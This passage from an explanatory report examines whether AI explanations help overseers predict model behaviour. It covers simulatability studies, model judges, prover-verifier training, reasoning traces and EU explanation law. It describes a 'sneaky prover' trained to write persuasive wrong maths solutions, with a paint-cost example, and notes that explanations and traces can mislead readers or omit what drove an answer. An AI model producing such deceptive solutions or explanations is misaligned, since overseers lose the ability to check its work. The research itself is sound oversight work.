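Later versions mostly explain features, which are patterns of activity that a separate program extracts from many neurons. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for example, Gemini Flash predicts each feature's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. The study found that choices about how to produce and score the explanations caused most of the variation in scores, so scores from different projects are hard to compare. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) identifies a more basic problem, which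 is that clues in the structure of some test data make it possible to score an explanation without reading it.

The model making the predictions can use what it learned in training as well as the explanation. If the explanation of a neuron is "payment terms", GPT-4 will correctly predict a high activation for "net 60". Priya might predict zero, because she doesn't know that "net 60" is a payment term. The high score would show that the explanation works for a reader with GPT-4's vocabulary.

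### Predicting answers to related questions

An overseer usually needs to predict what a whole system will do. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps people predict its answers to related questions, a property called counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly and gives the explanation "all birds can fly", you would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, it is right about penguins, but its explanation has misled you about its behavior.

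GPT-4 made this kind of mistake when asked whether it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It answered yes, explaining that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, it answered no.

Chen and colleagues measured how often readers' predictions were right:

> precision = correct predictions ÷ questions for which the explanation implies an answer

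Explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged about 80% precision on yes-or-no questions. To check the measure, the researchers made models justify answers they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect very bad explanations.

People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with its precision, meaning the accuracy of the predictions it led to. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.38. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make them more informative. Explanations that applied to a wider range of questions, as "Humans do not eat meat" does compared with "Muslims do not eat pork", were not more precise either.

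This measure doesn't show how well people could have predicted the answers without an explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) therefore reports a test in which 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers with and without its explanations. With explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

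Some explanations even led people to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. In one case, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, but it didn't. The explanation was persuasive but didn't contain the information needed to answer the new question.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same comparison, with and without an explanation. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends the method to longer outputs, such as news summaries. A reader who learns that a summary "should include the key event" can predict that a summary of a report on the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, even though they can't predict the exact wording. An agent's work is closer to this than to a yes-or-no question, because the administrator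 needs to predict what a merged record will contain, not how the agent will describe it.

Chen and colleagues had models write the questions from the explanations, but such questions are unlikely to reveal what an explanation leaves out. At the clinic, a developer could instead base the questions on randomly chosen pairs of records. If 21 of the 212 pairs have conflicting allergies, a random sample of 20 pairs has an 89% chance of including at least one of them.

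### When a model fills the gap

Chen and colleagues noticed that readers need some knowledge of their own to apply an explanation. If a model's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, a reader must know that pigs are omnivores to predict the model's answer about pigs. The researchers told people to follow the explanation where it applied and fill any gaps with ordinary human knowledge. When a model takes the reader's place, it may fill the gaps with specialist knowledge instead.

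Suppose a developer tests the clinic's message on ten pairs of records. In six, only the phone numbers differ. In the other four, the older record lists a penicillin allergy and the newer one has "none known". Before and after reading the message, the administrator and a language model each predict what the merged records will contain.

Before reading it, both guess three of the six phone numbers correctly and wrongly expect the system to keep all four allergies. After reading "the system will keep the newer entry", both get all the phone numbers right. But the model learned in training that some record systems store allergies as a single entry, so it also predicts that the merge will erase them:

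| | Administrator | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct before reading | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Correct after reading | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Improvement | 3 | 7 |

The developer might conclude from the model's perfect score that the message contains enough information for the administrator to decide whether to approve the merge. But the administrator would still approve a merge that loses four patients' allergy records.

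Subtracting the model's pre-reading score doesn't solve this problem. It removes the effect of knowledge that is useful by itself, but the model's knowledge about allergy lists became useful only in combination with the message. Asking the model to quote its evidence wouldn't help either. It could quote "keep the newer entry", which supports its prediction for anyone who knows how the system stores allergies.

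Results from real readers don't settle how often this happens. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people (0.49) about as well as people agreed with one another (0.50), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they asked a fairly narrow question, whether an explanation logically implied a particular answer.

Hong and Roth found a larger difference. Explanations improved the accuracy of their weaker model judge by about 30 percentage points and their stronger one by about 15, compared with two points for human volunteers. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the judges' figures cover explanations by three models and the volunteers saw only GPT-4's. But even on the same questions, a model judge and the volunteers made the same prediction only about 60% of the time. A developer who relied on the judges would probably have overestimated how much the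 explanations helped people.

A simulated reader adjusted to match real overseers might come closer, but the developer would first need data from those overseers.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

A test can also become part of training. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write solutions to school maths problems that a much smaller model could check. They call the model that writes the solutions the prover and the one that checks them the verifier. Training repeats two steps:

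1. The verifier learns to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier versions of the prover.
2. The prover writes new solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it has to write a correct solution that the verifier accepts. In the sneaky role, it has to write a wrong one that the verifier accepts.

In the most successful version, the reward depended on how the verifier's score for a solution compared with the average for that problem. Suppose a solution scores 2 points above the average. A helpful prover gets a reward of 2 if the solution is right and −2 if it is wrong, while a sneaky prover gets the opposite. If a solution scores at or below the average, either prover gets −1.

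The verifier trains on increasingly subtle mistakes from the sneaky prover. In one problem, Tom and Jerry need paint for 1,150 square feet, and each gallon covers 400. The sneaky solution adds up the areas correctly but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three. The remaining steps follow logically from that error, and the solution concludes that Tom and Jerry each pay $100 instead of $75.

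To find out whether the training helped people as well as the verifier, Kirchner and colleagues had 75 people judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator. They compared this method with training that rewarded only correct answers. The simpler training made the model better at maths, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible, and people became slower and less accurate at judging them. This result shows that rewarding correct answers can make a model's writing harder to read even without pressure to be brief, which Clark and colleagues suggest as a cause.

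When training included the verifier, people judged solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, the helpful prover solved many more problems than it had before training, and people could judge its solutions about as well as its earlier ones. It still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, a gap the researchers call the legibility tax.

In a pilot study with ten people, the sneaky prover's later solutions were harder to judge than its earlier ones. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result. Still, the pilot suggests that a solution written to deceive a small model can also deceive a person.

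The success of training depended heavily on the verifier's size. Training worked when the verifier had been trained with about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the computing power used for the prover's original training. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. When the two models were the same size, the verifier did not get better at resisting deception, and the solutions were hard to read. The researchers did not rule out that different settings would have helped in these cases, but a stand-in for a non-expert apparently has to be weak enough to need a clear explanation and strong enough to follow it.

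*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the legibility tax by leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions to be easier to check. This made the solutions clearer without reducing accuracy, but the study left testing on people to future work.

Both studies used maths problems, which normally contain all the facts needed to solve them, whereas the clinic's message lacks some of the facts needed to understand it. If the verifier already had information about how the records system stored allergies, it could approve a message that left this out, and training would not reward the agent for adding the explanation that the administrator needs. A smaller verifier is likely to have less background information, but it might still have some about allergy lists. The method also requires the developer to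 know which answers are right, at least during training.

### Reading a model's reasoning

A developer could also show the administrator the agent's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working out what to do. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared DeepSeek R1's traces with summaries of those traces, with explanations written afterwards, and with correct reasoning generated by a program. People rated the original traces the hardest to interpret and said they took more mental effort and were more frustrating to read. The ratings don't show how well people could use the traces to judge an answer.

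*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) evaluates reasoning traces without human readers. Some of its measures track a trace's length, repetition and changes of direction. Another gives the first part of a trace to a weaker model and measures how well that model can continue the work. This is closer to a test of understanding, but the weaker model could use its own knowledge to fill in a missing step that would leave the administrator stuck.

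Someone who understands every sentence of a trace may still not be able to tell which steps led to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how important each step was to the result, then tested whether the text alone revealed the important ones. The text revealed them reasonably well when the model's answer was wrong, but hardly at all when it was right. In the forecasting experiments, models' forecasts also benefited from knowledge that their written reasoning didn't mention. An administrator therefore can't assume that a sensible-looking trace contains everything that influenced the agent.

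### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limitations and interpret its output correctly. High-risk systems include those for certain listed uses, such as assessing job applicants or people's credit, and some that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. The clinic's record-keeping agent might not count as high-risk.

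The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It also changed the Act's rule on AI literacy. Organisations must support their staff in learning about AI, but they don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision may have a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the organisation relied on a high-risk system for one of the listed uses. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it isn't clear how much people can use this right before then.

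European data protection law gives people a right to information about some automated decisions. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too weak. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, states that an explanation of such a decision must enable the person to understand and challenge it. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard because it isn't concise and intelligible enough.

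The Court suggested that a company could instead tell the person how different personal data would have changed the result. A customer who learns how a higher income would have affected her rating can predict the result of applying again with that income. Chen and colleagues' method could test such an explanation by comparing customers' predictions for several other applicants with the system's results.

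Neither the ruling nor Articles 14 and 86 requires anyone to test an explanation on the people who will receive it. The ruling comes closest, because its standard depends on what the explanation enables a person to do. The AI Act's technical standards could still add more detailed requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development.
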